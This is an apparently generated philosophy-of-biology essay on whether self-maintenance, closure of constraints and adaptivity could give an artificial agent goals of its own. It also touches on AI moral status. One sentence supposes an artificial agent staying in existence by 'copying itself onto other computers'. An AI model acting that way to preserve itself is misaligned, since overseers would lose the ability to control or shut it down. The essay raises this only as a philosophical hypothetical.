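# Can self-maintenance give an artificial agent goals that no designer chose?

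## Goals an agent has and goals it is given

Biologists, philosophers and engineers describe a system as goal-directed when its behaviour tends towards some outcome and changes when something gets in the way. Animals, single cells, heating controllers and game-playing programs all fit this description. On the usual view, a machine has the goals that its designer or user gave it. But an organism has to feed, repair itself and avoid harm to keep existing, and one tradition in the philosophy of biology holds that this self-maintenance gives it goals that nobody supplied. If that is right, an artificial agent that had to keep itself in existence might acquire goals in the same way.

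A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point, say 20 degrees, and switches the boiler on when the room is colder. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* attributes the set point to a person, who programs it into a digital controller or builds it into the design of an analogue one. But a designer's aim is not always a goal of the device. Engineers design heating systems to burn as little fuel as possible, yet no part of the system represents that aim or corrects for departures from it. *For a science of layered mechanisms* therefore classes fuel saving as a pseudo-goal of the heating system and the set point as a true goal.

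A reinforcement-learning program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes how it acts to collect more reward over time. To train a program to get out of a maze, a designer might write a rule that gives one point at the exit and deducts a little for every step. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to specify what they want achieved but not how to achieve it. They also count the computation of reward as part of the program's environment, because the program cannot change it at will. The program may find a route that surprises its designer, but the designer's rule still determines which routes score higher.

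A bacterium swims towards compounds it can metabolise, such as sugar, and away from compounds that would inhibit its metabolism. The sugar feeds the chemistry that rebuilds the cell, and without that chemistry the cell breaks down. Nobody gave the bacterium this goal by setting a dial or writing a reward. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) use this behaviour as their classic example of a living thing telling good conditions from bad, and they hold that the difference does not depend on an observer's perspective. *Naturalizing relevance realization* holds that machines have only purposes imposed from outside, whereas for an organism "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". However, an agent can have a goal that neither it nor a designer chose. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence* traces the goals of organisms to natural selection and denies that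 a simple organism chooses its own purpose.

### Goal, norm, criterion, agent

A goal is a state or activity that a system's behaviour is directed at and can fail to achieve. A norm is a standard by which a system or one of its parts succeeds or fails. A criterion is the rule that defines success for the system, such as "hold the room at 20 degrees" or "stay in existence".

A thermostat's criterion, goal and norm are nearly the same. The criterion is to hold the room at 20 degrees, the goal is a room at 20 degrees, and the resulting norm is that a sensor reading three degrees too high is faulty. In a bacterium, the three differ more. If its criterion is to stay in existence, the resulting norm is that swimming into poison counts as a failure. Its goal is the sugar ahead of it. But the criterion doesn't specify sugar, so something else has to connect it to the goal.

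Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, defines goals more narrowly, as physical states that a system can monitor, needs in order to keep functioning, and tends to return to after a disturbance. On that definition, reaching the maze's exit is not a goal of the program, because the program runs just as well if it never gets out. The narrow definition suits the study of living cells, but it makes survival the source of goals by definition, and that claim is in dispute. The wider definition is therefore safer to use in this argument.

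An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) collects definitions that differ mostly in how much more they require. Maes (1993) required only that a system try to fulfil a set of goals, and all three systems above would qualify. Franklin and Graesser (1996) required a system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Under their definition, it is unclear whether the thermostat and the maze program qualify, because that depends on what makes an agenda a system's own.

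Sims makes the same point with a question from Man and Damasio, "Whose goals?" A machine might recognise threatening dogs correctly 99 per cent of the time and do nothing to avoid being mauled by them. It can succeed at the task its designers set and still be destroyed. Sims takes this as a sign that such a machine lacks something basic to intelligence. The example shows that the designers' criterion for success does not depend on the machine's survival. It does not show whether survival is a criterion for the machine itself or only one more thing that a person might want of it.

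### What "chosen by the designer" can mean

To say that a designer chose a system's goals can mean that the designer caused the system to exist, or that the designer wrote down what counts as success for it. A weaker meaning is that the standard of success applies only under a description that somebody picked. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about machines.

Making something gives the maker little control over what is good for it. Parents cause a child to exist without specifying what counts as the child's success. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl (2014) uses similar cases to argue that a machine can have ends of its own even if its designer's intentions explain them. Farmers plant corn for their own use, but a drought would be bad for the corn even if they had abandoned the field. Basl uses this example to answer the objection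 that a machine's ends belong to us because it exists only for our use. He also rejects the objection that a machine's ends are not its own because explaining them requires citing somebody's intentions. Dogs are as they are partly because of what early humans wanted, and if a parent steered a child into a career, an explanation of the child's preferences may have to mention the parent, but a promotion still benefits the child.

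The cases of the corn, the dog and the child show that where a goal came from does not settle whose goal it is. They do not establish the conclusion about machines, because each of the three has a living body to maintain or preferences about how things go, and either could make the goals its own. A thermostat set to 20 degrees would go on holding 20 without the intentions of the people who make and use thermostats, but it is hard to see what would then make 20 the right temperature and 22 a fault.

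A designer who writes the criterion by which a program is scored controls it much more closely than one who only brings it into existence. The maze program's designer wrote a rule that scores everything the program does. Designers also set the criterion in simulated evolution, where programs vary and the fitter ones leave copies. This is less obvious because nobody seems to tell the programs what to aim at, but as Sims points out, designers choose both the parameters of the simulation and the measure of fitness. A designer could also write "stay in existence" into a robot's reward, and survival would then be the designer's criterion, just as reaching the maze exit was. Self-maintenance offers something new only if the designer builds a machine that will run down unless it acts, and writes no criterion into it.

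Training makes it hard to separate influencing an agent from writing its criterion. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system could have what the philosopher John Rawls called a conception of the good, a view of what is worth pursuing that its holder can form, revise and act on. They do not think that present systems have these capacities. They consider the objection that a trained system is not the author of any such view because its training predisposed it to certain values. They reply that education and upbringing also predispose people to certain values, yet people still count as having ends of their own because they can revise what they were taught. This reply works well against the objection that somebody else shaped the system. It is weaker against the objection that somebody else wrote the system's criterion, since a parent who teaches honesty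 does not also compute a score that determines every later change in the child's mind. Much depends on whether the system can revise the standard that its designers trained into it.

In the weakest sense, a goal is part of how an observer describes a system, so someone other than the designer can choose it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can say that this is its goal, but can also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when an observer tries to infer from a system's behaviour which reward it is maximising. A reward of zero for every action in every situation fits any behaviour, because all ways of behaving earn the same total and so all are optimal. Behaviour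 alone therefore never identifies a single goal. The observer has to add some principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

A goal that the designer did not choose can therefore still depend on someone else's choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist studying a robot that another person built, for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist asks whether the robot's actions are consistent with trying to achieve some goal, and several goals may pass the test. Suppose the robot was built to sweep floors and keeps returning to its charger. "Stay charged" fits this behaviour, but so might "sweep the floor for as long as possible" or "visit that corner every two hours". If the theorist settles on "stay charged", it is the theorist who chose that goal, not the designer.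 Showing that a machine's designer never mentioned survival is therefore not enough to show that the machine itself has the goal of surviving.

### Objectivists and subjectivists

An objectivist holds that facts about a system determine its goals, whatever anyone chooses or finds useful to say. A subjectivist holds that a system's goals depend on attitudes or choices, which could be those of a designer, an observer or the agent itself. Most people mix these views. In *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Riccardo Cuciniello (2026) describes a common combination in which an artefact's goals lie outside it, in its maker's idea of the whole, while an organism is supposed to have goals intrinsically. This combination is subjectivist about artefacts, because the designer's attitudes determine their goals, and objectivist about organisms. In *Artificial Persons*,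 Howells-Whitaker and Lazar lean towards the agent's own attitudes, since they treat an agent that can specify and revise its ends as the authority on its own good. If all goals depended on attitudes of that kind, a bacterium would have none.

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that functions depend on observers. He argued in 1995 that biology contains only causes until people bring in values. On his view, we say that the heart's function, what it is for, is to pump blood because we value survival. If we valued above all the glorification of God by thumping noises, he wrote, the heart's function would be to thump, and if we valued death, cancer's function would be to hasten it. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* defends the objectivist view that functions, and the goal-directedness and norms that go with them, do not depend on human understanding.

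Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, locates what is right and wrong in Searle's argument by writing out the full form of a statement about function:

F(X, G, S, φ): the function of X, with respect to goal state G in system S, is to φ.

If X is the heart, then S is the mammal, φ is pumping blood, and G might be survival. The statement is true if and only if S's having G depends on X's doing φ. It is neither true nor false until G is specified. Its truth then depends on how mammals work and not on what anybody values, although our values explain why we bother to find out.

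Weber answers Searle about functions but does not resolve the question of goals. If the goal G is survival, the heart's function is to pump, but if G is noise, it is just as objectively true that the heart's function is to thump. The formula gives no reason to choose survival over noise. Weber acknowledges that defenders of the organizational account would reject this equal treatment of goals. On their account, a part's function is its contribution to the self-maintaining organization that maintains the part. They hold that an organism has a single goal state built into it, so nobody has to specify G. Self-maintenance would likewise have to determine G for an artificial agent without help from a designer or an observer.

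### What depends on the answer

Many writers tie having interests to having goals of one's own. A moral patient is a being whose welfare others must consider for its own sake. Basl grants for the sake of argument that a system without consciousness could have a welfare if its parts and processes are organized towards ends, but thinks that such interests hardly matter in practice. On this view, biologists could permissibly grow and destroy a million trees to learn about the origins of plant life. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* sets "having a good of its own" as the threshold for minimal moral status. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes a more demanding condition, that an agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. It treats this level of agency as plausibly sufficient for moral patienthood even without consciousness,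 while allowing that beliefs and desires may themselves require feeling. A machine that had goals merely because it had to keep itself going might meet Basl's condition but not the more demanding one.

### Three questions about survival

Whether self-maintenance can give an artificial agent goals that no designer chose depends first on whether there is a fact about what the agent maintains. An owner may replace a robot's arm, battery and processor over ten years, and a program may run as five copies at once. If the number of survivors depends on where somebody draws the agent's boundary, then anyone who says the agent survives has already chosen a boundary, before saying anything about goals. Abel and colleagues think the number does depend on the boundary, because in their view almost any agent has several plausible ones.

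Even if there is a fact about what persists and how its own activity helps, that fact so far only describes how a system keeps going. To derive a norm from it, an objectivist has to explain why stopping would count as a failure and not simply as a change. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* cautiously claims that a system that can maintain its own existence is at least a candidate for goal-directedness.

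A norm of staying in existence may not determine any particular goals. Sims holds that all of an organism's other tasks are organized around continued self-maintenance. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that people care about much more than survival, and that many of these concerns come from distinctively human social life. Riccardo Cuciniello argues that the simplest version of the organizational approach makes purpose respectable but reduces it to physiological upkeep. An artificial agent could have very different ways of staying in existence, such as guarding its power supply, making itself useful to people who then repair it, or copying itself onto other computers, and the norm does not determine which of these it should pursue.

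## What counts as self-maintenance

Rocks, thermostats and bacteria all persist for a while, but a bacterium, unlike a rock, has to act to do so. Several technical terms describe the steps between these two cases. People who argue about organisms and machines often shift from a weak term to a strong one, so it helps to take the terms in order of strength.

### From lasting to self-maintaining

Persistence is continuing to exist. A rock persists because its minerals form a stable lattice, which remains after the magma that produced it has cooled. Christensen and Bickhard point out in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness* that a damaged rock does no work to re-form itself, and that splitting a rock just gives two smaller rocks.

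A stable system also returns to some state after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when nudged, whereas a chipped rock stays chipped. Gravity and the shape of the bowl fully explain the marble's return, so the marble itself contributes nothing special.

In homeostasis, a mechanism responds to disturbances by counteracting them. The physiologist Walter Cannon used the word in 1929 for the way bodies keep their internal conditions steady, and the founders of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, later gave the idea a mathematical form. Their standard example is the thermostat. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, object that homeostasis doesn't capture what is distinctive about organisms. Cyberneticists define a homeostatic mechanism's goal as the range within which it holds some variable, whether a designer chose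 that range or the system would die outside it. Such a mechanism also stabilises something that already exists, as a thermostat does without making its own sensor or wiring.

Self-maintenance is activity by which a system helps to produce the conditions of its own continued existence. The usual minimal example is a candle flame. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) describes how the flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion to continue, vaporises more wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. The paper also gives the example of a layer of liquid on a hot plate. When the bottom becomes hot enough, the random motion of the molecules gives way to a pattern of rotating cells. Each cell is made up of billions of molecules moving together, and it determines which way each of them turns.

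Homeostasis and self-maintenance can occur separately. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but does not keep itself in existence. A flame keeps itself in existence, though no part of it detects and corrects departures from a range.

A flame also has only one way to keep itself going, and it cannot try another when the wax runs low. The philosopher Mark Bickhard introduced the term recursive self-maintenance for systems that switch between ways of maintaining themselves as conditions change. A bacterium keeps swimming straight while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and when the sugar thins out, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Both movements help to feed it, and its own chemistry switches between them. Larger organisms can do something similar after an injury. Mossio and colleagues describe how an organism can sometimes compensate when a part breaks down by shifting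 to a way of living that no longer needs it. Christensen and Bickhard give the example of a short-sighted primate that relies more on its hearing to detect predators.

A system can maintain itself without making its own parts. A robot could keep itself running by switching from its solar panel to a wall socket at sunset, even though people built its panel, motors and casing. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, or self-making, in the early 1970s for a more demanding kind of organization, in which a system continually produces its own components and boundary. For example, a living cell's metabolism makes the proteins that run it and the membrane that encloses it.

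Maturana and Varela held that autopoietic (self-making) systems have no goals, and that talk of purpose is at most a useful aid to research. Mossio and Bich reply that this position hides a real difference between organisms and everything else. But they also think the theory of autopoiesis describes the difference too vaguely, because it does not specify which constituents make up the circle of self-production, or how a system can be closed in this sense while matter and energy flow through it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed it up, have the defining features of autopoiesis. If he is right, an artificial system could be autopoietic and still be no better a candidate for having goals than an autocatalytic reaction.

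### Closure of constraints

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) try to remove the vagueness with a four-step definition. They begin with processes, which are changes that alter, consume or produce something, such as chemical reactions or the flow of oxygen from the lungs to the tissues.

A constraint affects a process without being changed by it. More exactly, C is a constraint on a process from A to B, at a timescale τ, if and only if:

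- at τ, the process has a different outcome or course with C than it would have without C;
- the features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process at τ.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the flow of oxygen. They bring oxygen near every cell, where otherwise it would only diffuse, and they keep their shape as it travels. An enzyme likewise speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. For Montévil and Mossio, the constraint in the heart is its architecture, which is nearly the same after each beat. The heart may seem to be a counterexample because it gives energy to the blood, but they count the chemical energy in its muscle cells as part of the process, which uses it up.

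The timescale τ is the characteristic pace of a process, not how long the process lasts. A bacterium may digest lactose for days, but the timescale for the digesting enzyme is the time the cell takes to digest a given quantity.

The third step is dependence. Constraint C₁ depends on constraint C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces features C₁ needs for its role. Enzymes depend on ribosomes, the cell structures that assemble proteins, because ribosomes channel the assembly without being used up. The dependence is direct if C₂ acts on the last step in producing those features.

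A set of constraints has closure if:

- every member depends directly on at least one other member;
- every member has at least one other member that depends on it;
- the set does not split into two separate closed sets.

A heat engine lacks closure. Its cylinder and piston turn the expansion of hot gas into work, but that work does not build or repair the cylinder. In a cell, some of the work renews the structures that made it possible. Mossio and Bich also argue that closure gives a system norms of its own, which requires further argument.

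### A toy cell with three constraints

Suppose a very simple cell has only a membrane, one kind of enzyme and one kind of pump. The membrane holds building blocks close together while they assemble into enzymes. The enzymes join half-finished pieces into pumps. The pumps take fat molecules from outside and insert them into the membrane.

| Constraint | Process it acts on | Timescale of action | Average lifetime without renewal | Constraint it depends on |
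|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Assembly of an enzyme | 1 minute | 10 hours | Pump |
| Enzyme | Joining of two halves of a pump | 1 second | 1 hour | Membrane |
| Pump | Insertion of a patch of fat into the membrane | 10 minutes | 5 hours | Enzyme |

All three affect their processes. Without the membrane the building blocks would drift apart, and without the pump the fat would stay outside. The halves of a pump might eventually join without the enzyme, but far too slowly to matter. Montévil and Mossio think this is typical of constraints in biology, which mostly speed up processes, so that something that might otherwise take centuries happens in seconds.

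All three also stay nearly the same while they act. The membrane lasts 600 times as long as the assembly of an enzyme, and an enzyme lasts 3,600 times as long as the joining of a pump. The pumps have the smallest margin, since if they last five hours on average, the cell loses about 3 per cent of them in the ten minutes it takes to insert a patch. The definition allows such approximations, just as chemists treat protons as permanent even if they eventually decay.

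The dependences form a loop. The pump renews the membrane, the membrane allows the enzyme to form, and the enzyme completes the pump. Each constraint acts on the final step in producing the next one, so the dependence is direct. Every constraint depends on another and has another depending on it. The set cannot be split into two closed sets, because the loop contains no smaller loop. The dependences in real cells are more complicated. For example, a pump also needs a membrane to sit in, and many constraints depend on the same few structures.

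Montévil and Mossio also infer that closure has to combine different timescales. The membrane acts over 1 minute and takes 10 minutes to renew, the enzyme acts over 1 second and takes 1 minute to renew, and the pump acts over 10 minutes and takes 1 second to renew. If we subtract each constraint's renewal time from the timescale on which it acts, the three differences add up to zero, because each duration is added once and subtracted once. Unless all the timescales are equal, at least one difference is therefore positive and at least one is negative. This means that some constraints in the loop renew things that act faster than they do, and others renew things that act more slowly.

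Over two days instead of one minute, the pumps replace the membrane several times, because it loses its molecules in about ten hours. The membrane then no longer satisfies the requirement that a constraint stay the same, and is instead something that the pumps produce. The pumps and enzymes wear out even sooner, so nothing in the toy cell is a constraint over two days and the closure disappears. A very short timescale is also a problem, because a tenth of a second into its work, the enzyme is still attached to a half-built pump and has not yet returned to its original shape.

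Someone could object that a barrier has surrounded the cell for the whole two days. Montévil and Mossio recognise this kind of ambiguity, and note that a cell replaces its individual enzymes but repairs its population of enzymes. In some cases they need a steady population to count as unchanged. For example, cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase quickly, but it acts on the much slower hardening of bone. Similarly, the membrane is not a constraint over two days if "the membrane" means a particular layer of molecules, but it may still be one if the term means a barrier that the cell constantly renews. The result therefore depends on what an observer picks out as the membrane as well as on the timescale.

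### Precariousness

A system is precarious if its parts or processes would run down without its continuing activity. Christensen and Bickhard trace the difference between precarious systems and others to thermodynamics. A rock is close to equilibrium and needs no work to stay there. The inside of a cell is far from equilibrium, with many substances at concentrations very different from those outside, and it stays that way only as long as the cell does work.

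Closure describes how the parts of a system renew one another, and precariousness concerns what happens when the renewal stops. Three steel machines that each made all the working parts of the next could have closure, but if somebody switched them off, they would stay intact for decades. The toy cell would lose most of its enzymes within a few hours, and a candle flame, though far simpler than either, would vanish in a moment. Mossio and Bich similarly point out that a computer's components do not disintegrate when somebody takes the machine apart. Precariousness is a matter of degree, because steel rusts and rocks erode too. But a robot that stops when its battery is flat is much less precarious than a bacterium that stops feeding, since a new battery will usually restart the robot.

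### Five systems compared

| | Rock | Candle flame | Thermostat | Water cycle | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Yes | Yes, while wax lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | No, a chip is permanent | Yes, after a slight draught | Yes, in room temperature | Roughly, over years | Yes, within limits |
| Homeostasis | No | No separate mechanism | Yes | No separate mechanism | Yes |
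| Self-maintenance | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Recursive self-maintenance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Autopoiesis | No | No, it makes neither wax nor wick | No | No, it makes no boundary | Yes |
| Closure of constraints | No | Not on the 2015 definition | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Precariousness | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Yes, rivers run dry without rain | Yes |

The thermostat passes the test for homeostasis and fails every later one. The flame is harder to classify, partly because the meaning of "closure" has changed. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues used it for any circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale reactions that sustain it. By that definition, flames had closure. They denied only that the parts of a flame have functions, because no part makes a distinct contribution to the single pattern they all sustain. The 2015 definition requires several constraints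 that renew one another, which a flame does not seem to have. Mossio and Bich report that specialists disagree about whether flames and similar systems constrain themselves even in some simpler way.

An argument that relies on the older meaning of closure applies to candles as well as cells, so anyone who argues that a machine has goals because it has closure has to specify which meaning they are using.

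### Does the water cycle maintain itself?

Clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes to form new clouds. Each body of water exists partly because of what it contributes to the others. Toepfer (2012), in *Teleology and its constitutive role for biology*, argues that basic biological concepts such as organism and ecosystem make sense only within a framework of purposes. According to Mossio and Bich, he also attributes purposes to circular systems outside biology, such as the water cycle. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, likewise credits him with suggesting that the water cycle shows closure. If that suggestion is right, then either rivers have goals or closure is not enough to give a system goals.

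Mossio and Bich reply that the water cycle is circular, but not in the way self-maintenance requires. It is a chain of transformations, so rain is used up when it turns into river water, whereas an enzyme is still there after it has helped to make a pump. The slope of the ground and the heat of the sun channel the water, but the cycle makes neither of them.

A riverbed directs the water and hardly changes over a day, but the water reshapes it over thousands of years. The bed therefore looks like a constraint that depends on the process it channels. Mossio and Bich accept that rivers alter their beds, but point out that there would still be a water cycle if they did not.

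This reply needs more than the fact that the ground and the sun are external to the cycle, because bacteria also rely on constraints that they did not make. Montévil and Mossio state that closure always holds relative to some external conditions. The reply is stronger where it compares what would happen without the constraints that each system makes for itself. A bacterium would cease to exist without its membrane, enzymes and pumps, whereas rain would still fall and run downhill if water had never cut a riverbed.

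That comparison separates the two cases well, but it tests whether the system would survive without its self-made constraints, and the definition of closure contains no such test. The test has to apply to all those constraints together, because Mossio and colleagues allow that a part can belong to a closed organization even if the organism could reorganize itself and live without it.

The answer may also change if the system includes living things. Mossio and Bich restrict their argument to the water, and allow that ecosystems and perhaps large climate systems could have closure because they contain organisms. Trees draw water from the soil and release vapour, some of which falls again as rain on the forest. The water cycle may therefore have closure if the trees are counted as part of it, even if the water alone does not.

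### The choice of timescale

Something is a constraint only in relation to a process and a timescale. Corti notes that choosing the appropriate viewpoint is not straightforward and depends on what the observer wants to explain. He adds that the standard answer is to use the characteristic time of the process in question.

That answer removes much of the observer's freedom to choose a timescale. For the assembly of enzymes in the toy cell, the relevant timescale is one minute, whatever the observer would prefer. However, the observer still chooses which process to ask about. Montévil and Mossio note that a study of oxygen transport could follow the blood around the whole body or only along one segment of a vein, and these have different timescales.

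An objectivist can treat this as Weber treated statements about function. "The membrane is a constraint on the assembly of enzymes over one minute" is true or false regardless of anyone's interests, because it specifies the constraint, the process and the timescale. The objectivist can then include every process at its own timescale and ask whether the whole network is closed. Montévil and Mossio do something close to this by treating the network as a single block that extends over many timescales. For an adult mammal, they include processes lasting from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its life. This is a good answer to the worry that closure disappears when someone picks a longer timescale, but it does not determine how long the longest timescale should be, or whether a constantly renewed membrane counts as one thing throughout.

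Nobody has a full list of the constraints in any organism, so Montévil and Mossio recommend attributing closure to the largest closed set in the available description. A better description could enlarge that set, so present claims about what belongs to a given system are provisional. Closure is still not subjective, because scientists can be wrong about it.

### How much a system has to produce

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set the most demanding standard. He held in 1991 that a system is alive if and only if it produces everything in it that, like an enzyme, makes a transformation happen without being transformed itself. Mossio and Bich require only that a system maintain at least some of the constraints that make its activity possible. This weaker requirement is easier to apply to real organisms, which depend on many things they do not make, but it leaves open how many constraints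 a system must maintain.

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) now considers closure too narrow a basis for purpose because it concentrates on self-production. He proposes basing purpose on an organism's ability both to produce and replace its parts and to control its internal dynamics and behaviour so as to maintain itself. This fits the bacterium better, since swimming towards sugar does not directly make any part of the cell. It could also make the theory easier to extend to machines, which are often good at control but poor at making their own parts. However, Bich still requires self-production, so a robot that controls itself well but replaces none of its parts would not qualify.

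How much an agent must do to maintain itself is harder to settle when others help. Montévil and Mossio consider a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Everyone benefits, but the hunting contributes to the cooks' upkeep only through many later steps, so Montévil and Mossio suppose that the dependence is too indirect for the group to have closure. A robot that earned money and paid a mechanic to repair it would be in a similar position. It would maintain itself in the broad sense, because it would help bring about the repair, but the constraints acting directly on the repair would be the mechanic's hands and tools.

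A robot that renewed only a few of its parts would raise a stranger problem. Suppose its pump, filter and valve continually rebuilt one another, but its casing and processor came from a factory. The pump, filter and valve could have closure. Montévil and Mossio use closure to draw the boundary of a system, and assign every constraint outside the closed set to its environment. By that rule, the self-maintaining system would be those three parts, and the robot's processor would belong to their environment.

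## The argument that self-maintaining systems have norms of their own

A bacterium breaks down if it stops feeding, but breaking down is not always a failure, since nobody says that a river has failed when it dries up or a fire when it burns out. Defenders of the organizational account think that a bacterium can fail because the way it maintains itself sets a standard for it, without any need for a designer or observer to supply one. Immanuel Kant thought that science could not establish such a claim, but its defenders start from his description of living things.

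### From Kant to Varela

Kant called organisms natural purposes. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* (Cuciniello, 2025) sets out the two conditions he gave for this term in 1790. The parts of a natural purpose must depend on their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets only the first condition. The watchmaker shaped each wheel to fit a plan of the whole, but the wheels do not make or repair one another. A tree meets both, because it turns nutrients into its own tissue, and its leaves, branches and roots keep one another alive.

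Kant did not conclude that science could show trees to have purposes. He thought science explains things through laws of motion, which apply equally to a healthy chick and a deformed one. A biologist who calls one of the chicks normal is comparing it with an idea of the whole animal. Kant regarded that idea as a guide for research, not a cause at work in the egg. This leaves much of the judgment about what is normal to the observer. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* gives the example of a butterfly that is half male and half female. A biologist could call it deformed, assign it to another kind, or decide that butterflies of its kind can be like that.

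Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, distinguish two ways later thinkers took up Kant's idea. Some treat purposes as a tool for finding mechanistic explanations. Others want to make purpose a legitimate scientific concept, and only this second project would help an objectivist.

The second project still uses a distinction drawn by the philosopher Hans Jonas. In 1953, as Bich recounts, he criticised cybernetics for confusing serving a purpose with having one. A thermostat serves the purpose of whoever wants a warm room. Jonas thought an organism has a purpose of its own because it must keep replacing the matter it consists of to remain what it is. He also thought we can recognise other creatures' concern for their continued existence because we are living bodies ourselves.

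In *Life after Kant* (2002), Francisco Varela and Andreas Weber (not the Weber who analysed statements about function) combined Jonas's idea with the theory of autopoiesis. Varela had earlier agreed with Maturana that autopoietic systems have no goals, but he and Weber now argued that they do. They held that a system that continually makes itself thereby has a point of view from which other things are good or bad for it, as sugar is good for a bacterium. They thought that modern research on self-organization allowed them to treat as fact what Kant could only speculate about.

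### The argument in five steps

Mossio and colleagues turned this tradition into an explicit argument in 2009. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In a self-maintaining system with closure, the parts help to maintain the whole, and the whole maintains the parts.
2. If the parts stopped doing this, the system would cease to exist.
3. The system's existence therefore depends on the effects of its own activity, so that activity matters to the system itself.
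4. The system and its parts therefore ought to do what keeps the system in existence.
5. Steps 1 and 2 state facts about the system, so this "ought" does not depend on an observer.

Suppose the pumps in the toy cell jam, so the membrane wears away and the cell breaks down. According to the argument, the pumps ought to insert fat into the membrane, so a jammed pump is malfunctioning. The argument also gives the whole cell a goal, since Mossio and colleagues identify a system's goal states with the stable conditions under which it can exist. They present this as an improvement on the cybernetic definition of a goal because it ties the goal to what the cell needs to exist.

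A pump malfunctions when it has a function that it is not performing, so the argument needs an account of function that allows this. Mossio and colleagues give a part a function if it contributes to maintaining the system's organization, if that organization produces and maintains the part, and if the system has several parts that contribute in different ways. A jammed pump no longer contributes, but it still meets the last two conditions because the cell made it and has other working parts. Sugar helps to maintain the cell but fails the second condition because the cell did not make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but give it no function.

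Step 2 is true of the heart but not of the eyes, because people can live without sight. Mossio and colleagues therefore weaken it by introducing the "regime of self-maintenance", which is any specific organization that a member of a class of systems can adopt without ceasing to exist or leaving the class. A person whose eyes fail changes regimes and has to find food and move around in some other way, but every regime open to human beings includes the heart.

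This repair fits the facts about blindness but makes step 4 harder to accept. If failure always ended the system, a defender could at least point to a drastic result. Here it can mean only a change from one regime to another, which may be a loss or an ordinary change. We don't call it a malfunction, for example, when a tadpole loses its gills and begins to live in a different way.

The claim that no observer is involved also needs a qualification, which Mossio and colleagues supply. Whether a part is indispensable depends on the environment, and which of its functions is primary depends on how someone has defined the class of systems. For instance, they count warming and humidifying air as the nose's primary function, and allow that holding up glasses could be a secondary one. They maintain that such distinctions are not arbitrary for any specified context. That defence is reasonable, but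 it means that the facts determine what each part contributes only once a class and an environment are specified.

The argument also applies to some nonliving things. Mossio and colleagues held in 2009 that closure is the basis for purposes and norms, and their looser definition of closure includes flames and hurricanes. On this view, a flame ought to keep itself hot enough to burn.

### Doing better or worse while alive

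The idea behind step 2 had already appeared in the early literature on autopoiesis. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, noticed how often that literature uses the phrase "otherwise it disintegrates". He agreed with Weber and Varela that living things have purposes, but he did not think autopoiesis alone could explain them. A system either produces its own components and boundary or it does not, so autopoiesis supplies at most an all-or-nothing norm.

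Suppose a cell dies if its store of sugar falls below 10 units, and the store is at 15 and falling by one unit a minute. For the next five minutes the cell keeps making its parts and boundary, so it satisfies the norm as fully as a well-fed cell does, and then it fails completely. By this norm, the cell was not doing badly, or even getting worse, at any point before it failed. A norm like this cannot explain why a shortage of sugar is bad for a bacterium that survives it, or why illness is bad for an animal that recovers.

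The cell may survive many disturbances without responding to the danger, because its chemistry happens to absorb them. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* compares such a system to a rubber band, which returns to its old shape after a moderate pull. If a disturbance is too large to absorb, one part fails, then the parts that depend on it fail, and eventually the whole system collapses.

Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct a drift towards breakdown before it happens. An adaptive cell detects that its store is falling while it still has 15 units, and swims somewhere else. If the store is rising, it stays where it is. The cell is alive in both cases, but it responds to them differently, which gives some meaning to the claim that a falling store is worse for it than a rising one.

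An observer could also have graded the first cell, since 15 units is closer to death than 40. Adaptivity makes the cell's own behaviour depend on that difference. But a thermostat's behaviour also depends on how far the room is from 20 degrees, so responding to a difference is not enough to give a system a norm of its own. To distinguish the two, Di Paolo has to point out that a person chose the 20 degrees, whereas the cell's limit is the point at which it falls apart. But this treats falling apart as the standard by which the cell does better or worse, which steps 3 and 4 had to justify.

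### The sun and the rain

Corti argues that nothing justifies it. He separates judgements about good and bad from judgements about correctness, that is, about what something ought to do, and he takes defenders of the organizational account to be making the second kind. His objection is that facts about what a system needs in order to exist do not imply any "ought". To show this, he applies the same reasoning to the weather:

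- Rain can exist only if the sun warms a body of water.
- Therefore, if the sun did not warm the water, there would be no rain.
- Therefore the sun's function, or what it ought to do, is to warm the water.

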